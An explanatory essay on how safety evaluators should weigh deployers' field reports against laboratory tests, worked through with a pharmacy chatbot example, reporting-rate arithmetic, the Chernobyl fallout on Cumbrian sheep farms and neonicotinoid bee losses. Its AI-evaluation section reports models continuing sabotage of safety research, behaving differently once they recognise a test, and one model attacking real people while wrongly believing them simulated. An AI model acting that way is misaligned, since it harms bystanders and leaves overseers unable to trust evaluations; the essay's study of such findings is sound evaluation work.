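# How safety evaluators should weigh field reports from non-expert deployers against laboratory evaluations

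## What laboratory evaluations and field reports can each show

Safety evaluators try to find out how a system can fail, how often and how badly, ideally before many people depend on it. Most of their evidence comes from laboratory evaluations, which are tests run under conditions the tester controls. For an AI model, the test may be a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) or a red-team exercise, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. For a pesticide, it may be a toxicity trial, and for a drug, a randomised experiment.

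A field report is an account of a system's behaviour in ordinary use from someone who was not running a test. Many come from deployers, the people and organisations that put a system to use, as distinct from the developer that built it. For example, a pharmacy that adds a chatbot to its website is a deployer. Its staff know their customers and trade well but probably have no training in testing software.

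Sometimes a system passes its laboratory tests and users still complain about it. An evaluator then has to decide whether to overturn the evaluation, run a new test or set the complaints aside. That decision is easier once the evaluator knows what the tests measured and what the users are reporting, because the test results and the complaints are often both accurate.

### Existence, rate and cause

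Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer to take ten times the proper dose of a medicine, and the pharmacist writes to the developer, "Since last week's update your chatbot keeps getting doses wrong." The pharmacist is claiming that the chatbot can recommend a tenfold overdose (an existence claim), that it does so often (a rate claim), and that the update is to blame (a cause claim).

A saved transcript can by itself show that the chatbot has recommended an overdose. If the developer had promised that this would never happen, one verified report refutes the promise, however many tests the chatbot has passed. To verify the report, someone has to check that the transcript is genuine, that the dose was wrong, and that the answer came from this chatbot and not from another page the customer had open.

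The same transcript provides almost no evidence of how often the failure occurs. The pharmacist would have an identical one whether the overdose appeared in one of 50 conversations or one of 50 million. Calculating a rate requires a denominator, the number of uses in which the failure could have occurred, and the person who encounters a failure rarely knows that number.

The cause of a failure is even harder to establish from a field report. The pharmacist saw a bad answer after the update, but not the answer that the old version would have given to the same question. A tester can put the question to both versions a few hundred times and compare the answers. Laboratory evaluations are strongest here because testers can change one thing and hold the rest constant. A reporter can also be right about an event but wrong about its cause, so disproving the reported cause does not show that the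 event didn't happen.

Laboratory results also have limits. OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations sorts the claims that evaluations usually test into three groups: whether a model can show a given capability, how well its safeguards hold, and how models compare under equal conditions. None of these is a measure of how often a model fails in ordinary use, but because results come as percentages, a hurried reader can easily mistake a test score for that failure rate.

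### How a clean test and a real failure can coexist

If a system fails dangerously once in 100,000 sessions, a tester who runs 1,000 sessions before release has only about a 1% chance of catching the failure, because the probability that all 1,000 go well is (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000, or about 99%. If people use the system for 10 million sessions a week after release, about 100 of those sessions will end in the failure. The tester can therefore see no failures while about 100 users a week see one, without anyone having made a mistake. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, the tester would have needed to run about 300,000 sessions.

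A clean run of 1,000 sessions is still useful. If the system failed once in 100 sessions, the probability of a clean run would be about 1 in 23,000, so the tester can rule out a failure that common. But a fault that occurs in 3 sessions per 1,000 would go undetected in about one such test in twenty, and at 10 million sessions a week it would produce 30,000 failures a week.

This arithmetic treats test sessions as a random sample of ordinary use, but testers can do better by targeting specific failures. Someone who suspects that the chatbot confuses milligrams with micrograms can ask it a thousand questions about micrograms. In a 2026 comparison of methods, OpenAI wrote that targeted evaluations can cover behaviours that hardly ever occur in deployment, while replayed real conversations represent only the risks above a certain frequency. But testers have to suspect a failure before they can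 target it, and field reports are one source of those suspicions.

### How many reports to expect

Users do not report every failure they meet, and some report failures that did not happen. A simple model keeps track of both. Let N be the number of uses, p the failure rate, t the reporting rate (the chance that a user who meets the failure reports it) and f the chance that a user who did not meet it reports it by mistake. Then

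expected reports = N(pt + (1 − p)f)

The first term is the number of true reports. Np uses fail, and a share t of those failures lead to a report. The second term is the number of mistaken reports, such as those from users who misread a correct answer or blamed the system for another program's error.

Suppose a system is used 10 million times (N) and fails in 1 use in 100,000 (p). If users report 5% of failures (t) and mistakenly report a failure in 1 in a million of the other uses (f), the 100 failures yield 5 true reports and the other uses yield about 10 mistaken ones. Most of the reports are wrong, despite the low rate of mistakes, because uses without a failure outnumber failures by about 100,000 to 1. An evaluator who discards all 15 reports because most are wrong also loses the only evidence of the 100 failures.

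Evaluators usually can't use the formula to work out a failure rate from a count of reports, because they seldom know t or f, and many combinations of p, t and f give 15. Those with access to real conversations can avoid this problem by sampling them.

The values of t and f also change, and publicity raises both. After a news story about overdoses, customers report bad answers they would otherwise have ignored, as well as good answers they have misunderstood. A rise in reports without a rise in failures is called stimulated reporting. The table below assumes that a story raises t from 5% to 20% and f from 1 to 10 in a million, with N still at 10 million.

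| Situation | True reports | Mistaken reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault, no publicity | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Fault in 1 of 100,000 uses, no publicity | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| No fault, publicity | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Fault in 1 of 100,000 uses, publicity | 20 | 100 | 120 |

A faultless system in the news produces more than six times as many reports as a faulty one that gets no coverage. The numbers are invented, but whenever publicity raises f substantially, a jump in complaints after a headline is only weak evidence that the system changed. Nor is the jump evidence that the system stayed the same. The story may have begun with a real failure, and the last row has 20 true reports to find, compared with 5 before.

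### Putting tests and reports on one scale

The likelihood ratio gives evaluators a common measure for the two kinds of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the fault is real, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the fault is not real. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is useless for the question. To apply it, an evaluator states the prior odds, the odds on the fault before the evidence came in, and multiplies:

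posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the evaluator starts with a 10% belief that the overdose fault exists at a rate of 1 in 100,000, which is odds of 1 to 9. The clean run of 1,000 tests had a probability of 99% if the fault is real and 100% if it is not, so it hardly changes the odds. If people report independently of one another, the chance of exactly 15 reports is about 10% if the system has the fault, when 15 are expected, and about 3.5% if it does not, when 10 are expected. The 15 reports are therefore about three times as likely if the fault is real, which raises the odds to roughly 1 to 3 and the belief to about 25%.

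That is a signal, meaning a pattern that justifies an investigation but is not yet a finding. It is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation assumes f is known. If one unaffected user in 670,000 reports by mistake, instead of one in a million, a faultless system will produce 15 reports a week.

Checking a report against the server log can provide much stronger evidence than counting more reports. If the evaluator finds the reported tenfold overdose in the log, the ratio rises far above 3, because such an entry is almost impossible unless the fault is real. A ratio of 1,000 seems cautious, and it would raise odds of 1 to 9 to better than 100 to 1. The evaluator doesn't have to check every report. If 5 of 15 reports are true, a random five will include at least one true report more than 90% of the time. How high the odds must be before anyone acts depends on the consequences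 of a false positive (calling a safe system faulty) and a false negative (calling a faulty system safe).

Several reports can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are independent, meaning that each author saw a separate event and was not responding to another report. Suppose the chatbot is tried at only five pharmacies, all five complain of the same fault, and a complaint from any one of them is four times as probable if the fault is real as if it is not. The evaluator starts with a 1% probability that the fault is real, or odds of 1 to 99. If the five reports are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 4^5 = 1,024, and the probability rises to about 91%. If four of the pharmacists wrote only because they had read the first one's message, and would have done so whether or not the fault was real, the combined ratio is still 4 and the probability rises to only about 4%. The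 five complaints could be worded identically in both cases, so evaluators need to ask when each reporter first noticed the problem and what they had read by then.

### Why testers miss failures that users meet

Laboratory evaluations miss some failures because the failures are rare. They also miss some that are common enough to find, because testers set up the wrong conditions or look for the wrong thing in the results.

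The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, would sabotage AI safety research. Neither did so spontaneously, but in tests of whether a model would continue sabotage already under way, Mythos Preview did so at about twice the rate of the older Opus 4.6. Testing only for spontaneous sabotage would have missed this difference. AISI warned that it had tried a limited number of scenarios and that its results could not rule out models undermining safety work in real conditions.

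Scoring can also hide failures, because a benchmark usually gives a model one attempt per question and averages the results, whereas people in ordinary use ask much the same question again and again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that are easy for people, grouped in families of four close variants. In one prompt, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and across the variants in a family. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model got right at least once and what it got right every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Errors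 in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text.

*Humanity's First Exam* is a laboratory evaluation that began with field reports. Kelly and colleagues collected widely shared posts from X and Reddit in which users showed new models failing at elementary tasks, identified the kinds of skill involved, and wrote new prompts for each kind. This let them test the weaknesses the posts suggested and calculate failure rates over a known set of prompts. But they included a seed prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, so the scores don't estimate how often these models fail on easy questions in general.

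In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), two OpenAI models had first-run scores with overlapping margins of error on 25 solvable problems. When the runs were repeated, GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems every time, but there were only 16 that GPT-6 Sol solved in all three runs. A deployer who complained that Sol was erratic would have been right, but an evaluator with only a single-run score would have had no reason to believe the complaint.

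#### Models that recognise a test

Many language models can recognise when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, so evaluators cannot take for granted that models behave the same way under test as in deployment. If they behave differently, the test results lose their validity, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench*, a benchmark for this ability. Safety benchmarks assume that behaviour is the same, which *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, calls a silent assumption.

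*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 could tell test scenarios from deployment when prompted to. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of the runs of one test in December 2026, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation. This second result doesn't measure the same ability, because a model that suspected a test just as often in ordinary conversations would be unable to tell the two apart. A model that suspects a test also may not change its behavior.

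The main question is whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, and the findings are mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises a finding by Knecht and colleagues (2026) that reasoning models' remarks about being tested have little effect on their behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found a large effect in one model. Adding a single line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced how often Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting illicit shortcut from 34% of runs to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the result, which came from a couple of days' work on one task, as very tentative.

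Laboratory evaluations can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared the decisions of six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's objective changed its success rate a lot, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. The models that most often stated a wrong guess about the objective had the largest gaps, which suggests that they did worse in the evaluations because they misunderstood what was being tested.

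There is no standard way to correct laboratory results for evaluation awareness, and developers do not always publish what an outsider would need to work one out. In its own audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little indication of how much the choices changed, or in which direction.

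Evaluation awareness weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people uninvolved in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning includes such a belief. That seems right for evidence that a model can behave badly, since a model that wrongly concludes it is in a simulation can make the same mistake in deployment. But a rate of bad behaviour measured under that belief is much harder to apply to ordinary use.

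#### When the tested system is not the one in use

The developer tests a model. The pharmacy runs that model with a database of medicines, a page of instructions and perhaps a pharmacist who reads the answers, so its system may be very different from what the developer tested. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) examines how people reason from one to the other, and argues that two sound studies need not combine into one sound inference.

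Reynolds gives a legal example with invented numbers. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers who follow a written procedure catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own sources. If that product overlooks a controlling case (a precedent that decides the question) on 20% of requests, one in five reviewed memos still has a serious defect, even though both percentages are correct. The benchmark didn't test searching, and the reviewers were looking for fabricated citations, not missing cases. Something similar has happened with real products. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because of how they were built, and Magesh and colleagues (2025), whom Reynolds cites, then measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

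Reynolds recommends recording five things for each study: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period. If two studies differ on any of these, anyone applying the findings of one to the other needs an argument or new data to justify doing so. Reynolds borrows the term *projectibility* from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to describe whether a finding can justifiably be extended from observed cases to unobserved ones.

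Matching on all five is necessary but not enough. Suppose the better of two systems produces drafts with 10 defects and the worse produces drafts with 90, and reviewers catch 90% of the total. They could have caught 85 of the worse system's defects and only 5 of the better one's. This would happen if the better system's errors were mostly omissions, which are hard to spot. Anyone who applied the 90% to the better system would overestimate how well review works for the system a buyer is most likely to choose.

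Reynolds applies his list to pairs of studies, but it works equally well for comparing a study with a complaint. The pharmacist's transcript has an object (the chatbot with its database and instructions), a population (customers asking about doses), conditions, an outcome and a date. If the developer's clean score came from testing an earlier version of the bare model on examination questions, the transcript does not contradict it, and the developer cannot use the score to dismiss the transcript. The useful next step is to test the pharmacy's configuration on the questions its customers ask.

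## Cumbrian sheep farmers and the Chernobyl fallout

In 1986, British government scientists applied a finding from lowland soils to hill farms, where the soil is different. They forecast that radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident would clear from the farms' sheep in about three weeks. The government lifted the last restrictions on the farms' sheep 26 years later. The farmers knew a good deal about hills and sheep that the scientists ignored, and sociologists have argued for decades about what kind of knowledge that was.

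### From three weeks to 26 years

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. In the first week of May, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium onto upland Britain, including the fells (open hills) of Cumbria in north-west England. Ministers and scientists at first dismissed the effects as negligible, but on 13 May the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food found 1,500 becquerels of radioactive caesium per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb, above the official limit of 1,000. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) On 20 June the ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks, and Scotland followed four days later. In total, the restrictions covered about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep, a fifth of the national flock, according to Nisbet (2026) in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*.

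A three-week ban would have cost the farmers little, because few hill lambs are ready for sale before late August. But on 24 July the government extended the ban indefinitely. Hill farms have very little valley grass, so farmers who couldn't sell their lambs risked starving their breeding ewes as well. From August they could sell a contaminated sheep once inspectors had marked it with paint, but nobody could slaughter it until it passed a later test, and prices for marked sheep collapsed. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992), a sociological study based on more than 50 interviews with farmers, officials and others, reports that scientists kept advising farmers to wait because the contamination would soon fall. Farmers who waited found that it had not fallen and that they had sold too late to get compensation.

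The number of restricted farms in England and Wales fell by about 90% by August 1990, but by only another 4% over the next ten years. The restrictions ended on 1 June 2012, in large part because officials had changed how they measured risk. The Food Standards Agency, which had taken over from the ministry, stopped relying on the amount of caesium in a kilogram of lamb and instead estimated the radiation dose to the people most exposed through eating it. The estimated dose averaged less than 0.09 millisieverts a year, against a reference level of 1. According to Nisbet, officials had kept the old limit for years after the emergency without questioning it. The 26 years of restrictions therefore don't show how long the lamb was unsafe to eat. The forecast was still badly wrong, because it was about caesium levels, and those stayed high.

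### Why the forecast failed

The scientists were right about the sheep. A lamb excretes caesium quickly, and if it takes in no more, its level halves about every 12 days:

level after t days = starting level × (1/2)^(t/12)

A lamb that starts at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram drops below 1,000 in about a week, and any lamb that starts below about 3,300 does so within three weeks.

But the formula holds only for a lamb on clean grass. If the grass is contaminated, the lamb's level stops falling once it absorbs as much caesium each day as it excretes. A 12-day halving time means it excretes about 5.8% of its caesium a day, so a lamb at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram would stay at that level if it absorbed 87 becquerels a day per kilogram of meat.

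The scientists expected the new grass to be clean because they thought the soil would trap the caesium, as clay does. *Thirty years after the Chernobyl accident* (Beresford, Fesenko and colleagues, 2016) describes how caesium ions replace potassium ions between the layers of a clay mineral's crystals. The edges of the layers then collapse and hold the caesium where roots cannot easily take it up. But upland soils are mostly acid and peaty, and their organic matter can prop the layers open, so even the clay they contain traps less. The caesium that fell on Cumbria was also more mobile than the caesium that fell near the reactor. Near the reactor, about 75% was in forms that do not readily dissolve or exchange with the soil, much of it inside particles of nuclear fuel. In Cumbria the share was about 10%, so nearly all the caesium on the fells could move from the soil into grass and then into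 lambs.

Lowland farmers unintentionally showed that the forecast was accurate for their soil. According to Wynne, they bought marked hill sheep cheaply, kept them on their own land until the caesium had gone, and resold them at a large profit.

Before 1986, researchers had studied erosion in peaty soils and how deep substances leached, but not whether caesium stayed chemically mobile. Measurements on clay would have come out the same whether or not caesium stayed mobile in peat, so they provided almost no evidence about the hills (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had understood the problem at the time and had warned the government, but that its advisers, who were mainly physical scientists, ignored them. Wynne treats the question of who knew what as unsettled. If the ecologists were right, the government could have corrected its forecast by asking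 a different group of scientists.

### What the farmers knew

The farmers' best-founded objections were to the advice and the experiments. Officials told them to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley pastures, but a hill farm has so little valley grass that, as one farmer put it, the lambs would turn it into a desert in days. Losing that grass would also affect the next year's lambs. One official expected contamination levels to fall when the sheep went onto imported feed, and mentioned straw, which the farmers said sheep would not eat. Farmers also knew where their flocks grazed on the open fells and how much conditions varied between farms in one valley, and even within one farm, while the scientists' averages covered much larger areas.

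The clearest example is a trial of bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread it at different concentrations on fenced plots of fell and compared the sheep there with sheep on untreated land. The farmers warned that hill sheep, which are used to roaming, would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. According to Wynne, the scientists went ahead and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reasons the farmers had given. He adds in a footnote that the experimenters' published paper acknowledged the sheep had lost weight, but suggested that the bentonite might be responsible and did not consider the fences. Weighing fenced sheep with and without bentonite, alongside sheep left to roam, would have separated the two explanations, but Wynne gives no such comparison. The farmers' explanation is more credible because they predicted the weight loss before the trial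 began.

Farmers also saw how rough some of the measurements were. One described a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed the radiation test and the inspector got the number down to three by retesting them. Retesting only the failures can correct the results for sheep that failed by mistake but not for those that passed by mistake, so it biases the results towards passing. An evaluator who reruns only the failed cases of a benchmark introduces the same bias. The retesting doesn't seem to have put contaminated meat on sale. Nisbet reports that in 1989 inspectors checked more than 11,000 carcasses at slaughterhouses that took sheep from the restricted areas and found none above the limit.

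The farmers had no better information than the scientists for forecasting how long the contamination would last. They did not know how caesium behaves in peat, and neither Wynne nor Nisbet describes farmers predicting in June 1986 that the contamination would last for years. In a BBC interview quoted by Nisbet, a Welsh farmer recalled that they had been told, and had presumed, that it would be over in weeks or months. Repeated measurements of caesium, not the farmers' experience, showed that the forecast was wrong.

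### The Sellafield suspicion

Many Cumbrian farmers believed the caesium had come from Sellafield, a nuclear reprocessing plant on the nearby coast. The area that stayed under restriction formed a crescent almost centred on the plant. In 1957 a reactor fire on the site, then known as Windscale, had spread caesium and iodine over much the same part of the Lake District, and the authorities had kept much about it secret. When farmers asked for caesium measurements taken on the fell tops before 1986, the ministry sent them figures for the coastal lowlands. One farmer had noticed that steam from the cooling towers met the fells just where the contamination was worst.

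Scientists could test the suspicion by comparing two isotopes, caesium-137 and caesium-134. Caesium-134 decays much faster, so the ratio of 137 to 134 rises as nuclear material ages. Fresh fallout from Chernobyl had a ratio of about 2 to 1, while typical material from Sellafield, which had spent years in storage or in the ground, had a ratio of about 10 to 1. For at least the first year, scientists told public meetings that the ratio in the deposits matched Chernobyl and that Sellafield was not to blame. Wynne reports a later admission that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

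The two statements can be reconciled because a ratio measured in soil or grass is an average over everything that has fallen there. If Chernobyl and older Sellafield material each supplied half the caesium-137 in a sample, the ratio would be about 3.3 to 1. Plenty of caesium-134 proves that some of the fallout is fresh, but not that all of it is. Farmers who thought that the fells had been contaminated before 1986, and that the local site had contributed, were right, but those who thought that none of the contamination came from Chernobyl were wrong. The figure of one half doesn't show how much Sellafield contributed, because it counts fallout from weapons tests and the fire together.

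The suspicion justified measuring the fells, but it was weak evidence of where the contamination came from. The number of people who shared it added little to that evidence, because most of them were reasoning from the same map and the same memories of 1957. Officials would also have had trouble counting them, since farmers kept the belief out of media interviews because relatives and neighbours worked at the plant. Wynne (2008), in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?*, recalls one farmer whose brother worked there. In the terms used earlier, the reporting rate was low for reasons unrelated to the strength of the evidence.

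### Lay people or specialists?

Wynne's 1992 paper attacked the idea that people reject scientific advice because they fail to understand it. In his account, the farmers judged the scientists by their record, much as some citizen-science projects score their volunteers. The same experts had confidently announced that there would be no effects, and then that the effects would last three weeks, and had not admitted either mistake, so the farmers saw little reason to believe them about isotopes. Wynne traces this distrust to social relationships and identity. The farmers felt that advice treating every farm as alike dismissed their skill, while locally based ecologists who listened and admitted uncertainty soon earned a better reputation. Interviews are good evidence of why the farmers distrusted the scientists, but weaker evidence of who was right. Over Sellafield, a reasonable distrust led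 some farmers to dismiss a measurement that was partly sound.

By 2002 Wynne's study was becoming the standard example of "lay expertise". In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) reject that phrase as a contradiction in terms and call the farmers experience-based experts, meaning people with specialist skills but no formal qualification in them. They stress that such experts belong to small specialist groups and are not spread throughout the population. Collins and Evans also distinguish contributory expertise, enough to add to a field, from interactional expertise, enough to hold a useful conversation with those who work in it. The farmers' contributory expertise exceeded the ministry scientists' in some respects, but the scientists lacked the interactional expertise to absorb it. Collins and Evans suggest that a go-between, such as a Greenpeace scientist or Wynne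 himself, might have helped.

On this view, the case supports neither lay opinion nor scientific opinion in general. Collins and Evans give scientists working outside their specialism no more technical authority than any other citizen. A physicist who knew nothing about hill farming, for example, should have deferred to the farmers about fences.

At one point they overstate the farmers' experience, crediting them with long familiarity with sheep on mildly radioactive grassland. The farmers had kept sheep near Sellafield for decades, but they could not see, smell or measure caesium, and hardly anyone had monitored the fells before 1986, so they had no way to learn how it behaved.

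Wynne replied to Collins and Evans in *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003) and took up the dispute again in 2008. He said his claim was that people know more than experts suppose, and know some relevant things better than experts do. He denied claiming that the public knows better than scientists. He also thought Collins and Evans had misunderstood the dispute, which for him was about who decides what the question is. Officials treat a public controversy as a question of risk, hand it to risk specialists, and take any disagreement for ignorance of the science. Wynne argues that every citizen is entitled to a say in which questions matter, though not that every citizen can answer the technical ones. Collins and Evans leave the choice of questions to politics. Wynne objects that this choice cannot be separated from the technical questions, because it determines whose knowledge is relevant.

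Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and public policy, also published a critical comment, *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003). *Understanding Loweswater* (Waterton, Norton and Morris, 2006) summarises the objection that she, Wynne and Arie Rip made, which is that the scheme tends to centre expertise on a core group of scientists. *No Funeral Bells* (Jasanoff and Simmet, 2017) argues that deciding which facts are important is itself a value judgment, and that the ways societies produce facts for government already contain judgments about how to use expertise.

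The end of the restrictions supports Wynne and Jasanoff on this point. The agency reached a new decision about the lamb largely because it had stopped asking how many becquerels per kilogram the meat contained and started asking what dose consumers would receive. But consulting more people did not automatically produce a better question. Nisbet writes that farmers and others consulted over the first 20 years overwhelmingly favoured keeping the existing controls. Wynne also denies that the public knows better than scientists, so nobody in the dispute argues that an evaluator should give weight to a report merely because it comes from an outsider.

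### Contact with the missing conditions

Collins and Evans's argument suggests weighing a field report by whether the reporter has repeated contact with the conditions that the evaluation left out. The hill farmers had that contact with grazing, as beekeepers do with the condition of their hives. Every year the farmers dealt with open fells, scarce valley grass and roaming sheep, all of which the government scientists had left out.

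Contact helps only if the reporter can see the result. A farmer who fences in hill sheep can watch them get thinner, but farmers walked on peat every day without learning anything about caesium. An evaluator should apply the test to each claim rather than to the reporter. The same farmer could be an excellent witness on the bentonite trial, be uninformed about soil chemistry, and raise useful suspicions about Sellafield.

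The test is also worth applying before an evaluation starts, when the answer is easy to act on. The bentonite researchers could have checked the farmers' warning by adding a group of unfenced sheep, without first deciding whether the farmers were right. Similarly, a developer preparing to test a pharmacy's chatbot could ask the staff how customers word their questions about doses, since the staff hear those questions all day. The staff would know much less about whether last week's update caused the chatbot's errors.

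## Beekeepers and the safety tests for neonicotinoid insecticides

Beekeepers notice when their colonies fail, but they cannot see insecticide in pollen or a virus in a bee. Starting in the 1990s, many beekeepers in France and later the United States blamed heavy losses on neonicotinoids, a class of insecticides that attack the nervous system. The beekeepers were right that the safety tests left out important kinds of exposure. Later experiments found harm to wild bees but gave much weaker support to the claim that neonicotinoids were killing honey bee colonies on a large scale.

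### What the beekeepers saw

Farmers often plant seed coated with neonicotinoids. The growing plant carries the insecticide into all its tissues, including the pollen and nectar that bees collect. Insecticides that spread through a plant this way are called systemic.

French sunflower growers first used Bayer's seed coating Gaucho, which contains the neonicotinoid imidacloprid, in 1994, and reports of bee deaths followed at once (Maxim, Widschut and van der Sluijs, 2014). According to Maxim and van der Sluijs in *Seed-dressing systemic insecticides and honeybees*, beekeepers reported that many bees did not return to their hives in summer. They also reported that other bees huddled on the ground or hovered, disoriented, in front of the hive, and that colonies died over the winter.

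Heavy hive losses began in the United States in the winter of 2004–2005. Kleinman and Suryanarayanan (2011) report in *Disappearing Bees and Reluctant Regulators* that several commercial operations lost between 30% and 90% of their hives, compared with the usual loss of about 15% from mites, common diseases or poor nutrition. The adult workers had gone, leaving behind the queen, the young bees and large stores of honey. Researchers named this pattern colony collapse disorder.

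Commercial beekeepers truck their hives around the country to pollinate crops. They noticed that colonies collapsed several months after working near fields treated with imidacloprid or similar insecticides. Older pesticides had killed bees immediately. The beekeepers reasoned that the new ones worked slowly because bees carried home pollen and nectar containing a little insecticide, the colony stored the food, and developing bees ate it for months.

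These reports were strong evidence of losses. A beekeeper can hardly mistake an empty hive and knows how many hives there were at the start, so the reports came with the denominator that most field reports lack. Beekeepers are also skilled at judging living colonies. The signs they use include the pattern of developing young on the comb, the smell of the hive, and a high-pitched noise that bees make when they have no queen (Suryanarayanan 2016, *Intractosoma*).

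The reports were much weaker evidence of the cause. US beekeepers move most colonies at least twice a year (Lamas, Rinkevich and colleagues, 2026, *Viruses and vectors tied to honey bee colony losses*), so a colony that collapses has usually been exposed to several crops, many chemicals and other beekeepers' bees. Suppose that 90% of commercial hives spend part of the summer near a treated field. About 90% of collapsed colonies will then have been near one even if the insecticide is harmless. If the insecticide causes every collapse, the figure is 100%, so each collapsed colony that had been near a treated field gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. To learn more, someone would have to compare collapse rates in similar colonies kept near treated fields and away from them.

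### What the safety tests left out

The basic bee test at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) measured acute toxicity. Testers gave adult bees a single dose and worked out the dose that would kill half of them within a few days. A bee that lived but could no longer find its way home counted as a survivor, although its colony would have lost a worker.

EPA officials acknowledged to Kleinman and Suryanarayanan that the agency's risk assessments did not systematically consider doses too small to kill, whether brief or prolonged. The assessments also did not cover interactions between insecticides and other stresses, such as disease, or the effects on young bees. The beekeepers' explanation involved small doses, long exposure and young bees, so a reassuring acute test was almost no evidence against it, just as measurements on clay were a poor guide to the Cumbrian fells.

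In other laboratory studies, researchers fed bees small doses of neonicotinoids over long periods, at levels comparable to those in the pollen and nectar of treated crops. The doses impaired the bees' learning, memory and behaviour and shortened their lives. EPA officials called this a cause for some concern but found the data too inconsistent to justify restrictions. They also pointed out that harm to individual bees in a laboratory doesn't necessarily mean harm to colonies in the field, and asked for field experiments on colonies.

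Much of the research on small doses also did not meet Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), a set of standards for who may conduct a safety study and how they must set up, perform, record and interpret it. These standards make careless work easier to catch, but Kleinman and Suryanarayanan complain that the EPA typically excluded noncompliant studies from its rulemaking, even when they were academically sound. Beekeepers and public researchers also struggle to afford compliance. And GLP compliance shows only that the testers followed an approved procedure, which may not include the exposure in dispute.

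As of 2011, the EPA gave beekeepers' own observations no weight in rulemaking. Officials regarded them as anecdotal because beekeepers do not isolate one variable and hold the others constant. This was a good argument against using the reports to establish cause, since a beekeeper whose hives were exposed to an insecticide, a virus and a poor diet in the same summer cannot tell which one killed them. But the agency also had to decide what to test, and the reports were valuable for that because beekeepers had specified a group of chemicals, a route into the hive, a delay of months and the bees most likely to suffer. An agency can refuse to ban a product on the basis of such reports and still use them to design its next experiment.

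### Which error to prefer

Kleinman and Suryanarayanan argue that the EPA's approach favoured false negatives, or calling a harmful insecticide safe. Experimenters usually accept an effect only if a difference as large as the one they observed would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. This convention limits false positives but not false negatives.

A small experiment can be much more likely to miss a real harm than to find a false one. Suppose an insecticide doubles a colony's risk of dying over the winter, from 15% to 30%, and an experimenter compares 20 exposed hives with 20 unexposed ones. The experimenter will miss the effect about four times in five. If the insecticide is harmless, the experimenter will wrongly find an effect only about one time in 20. A result of "no significant difference" is therefore about 80% likely if the insecticide is harmful and 95% likely if it is not,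 a likelihood ratio of 0.84. An evaluator who thought harm 50% likely before the experiment should still think it 46% likely afterwards. To miss the effect only one time in five, the experimenter would need about 120 hives in each group.

Kleinman and Suryanarayanan describe such conventions as "matters of social history, not nature". Beekeepers lose colonies if regulators leave a harmful insecticide on sale, while manufacturers lose sales if regulators restrict a harmless one. A regulator who waits for conclusive proof of harm therefore chooses to leave the risk with beekeepers. Kleinman and Suryanarayanan argue that manufacturers should have to show that their products are safe, and that regulators should act on suggestive evidence in the meantime.

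They seem right that this is a choice about values, because no experiment can settle whose losses matter more. But the beekeepers' preferred error also carries risks. Farmers who lose neonicotinoids may return to older insecticides that are worse for people and the environment, a fear that Kleinman and Suryanarayanan call not entirely unreasonable. Beekeepers could suffer too, because if something else is harming their bees, a campaign against neonicotinoids won't address it.

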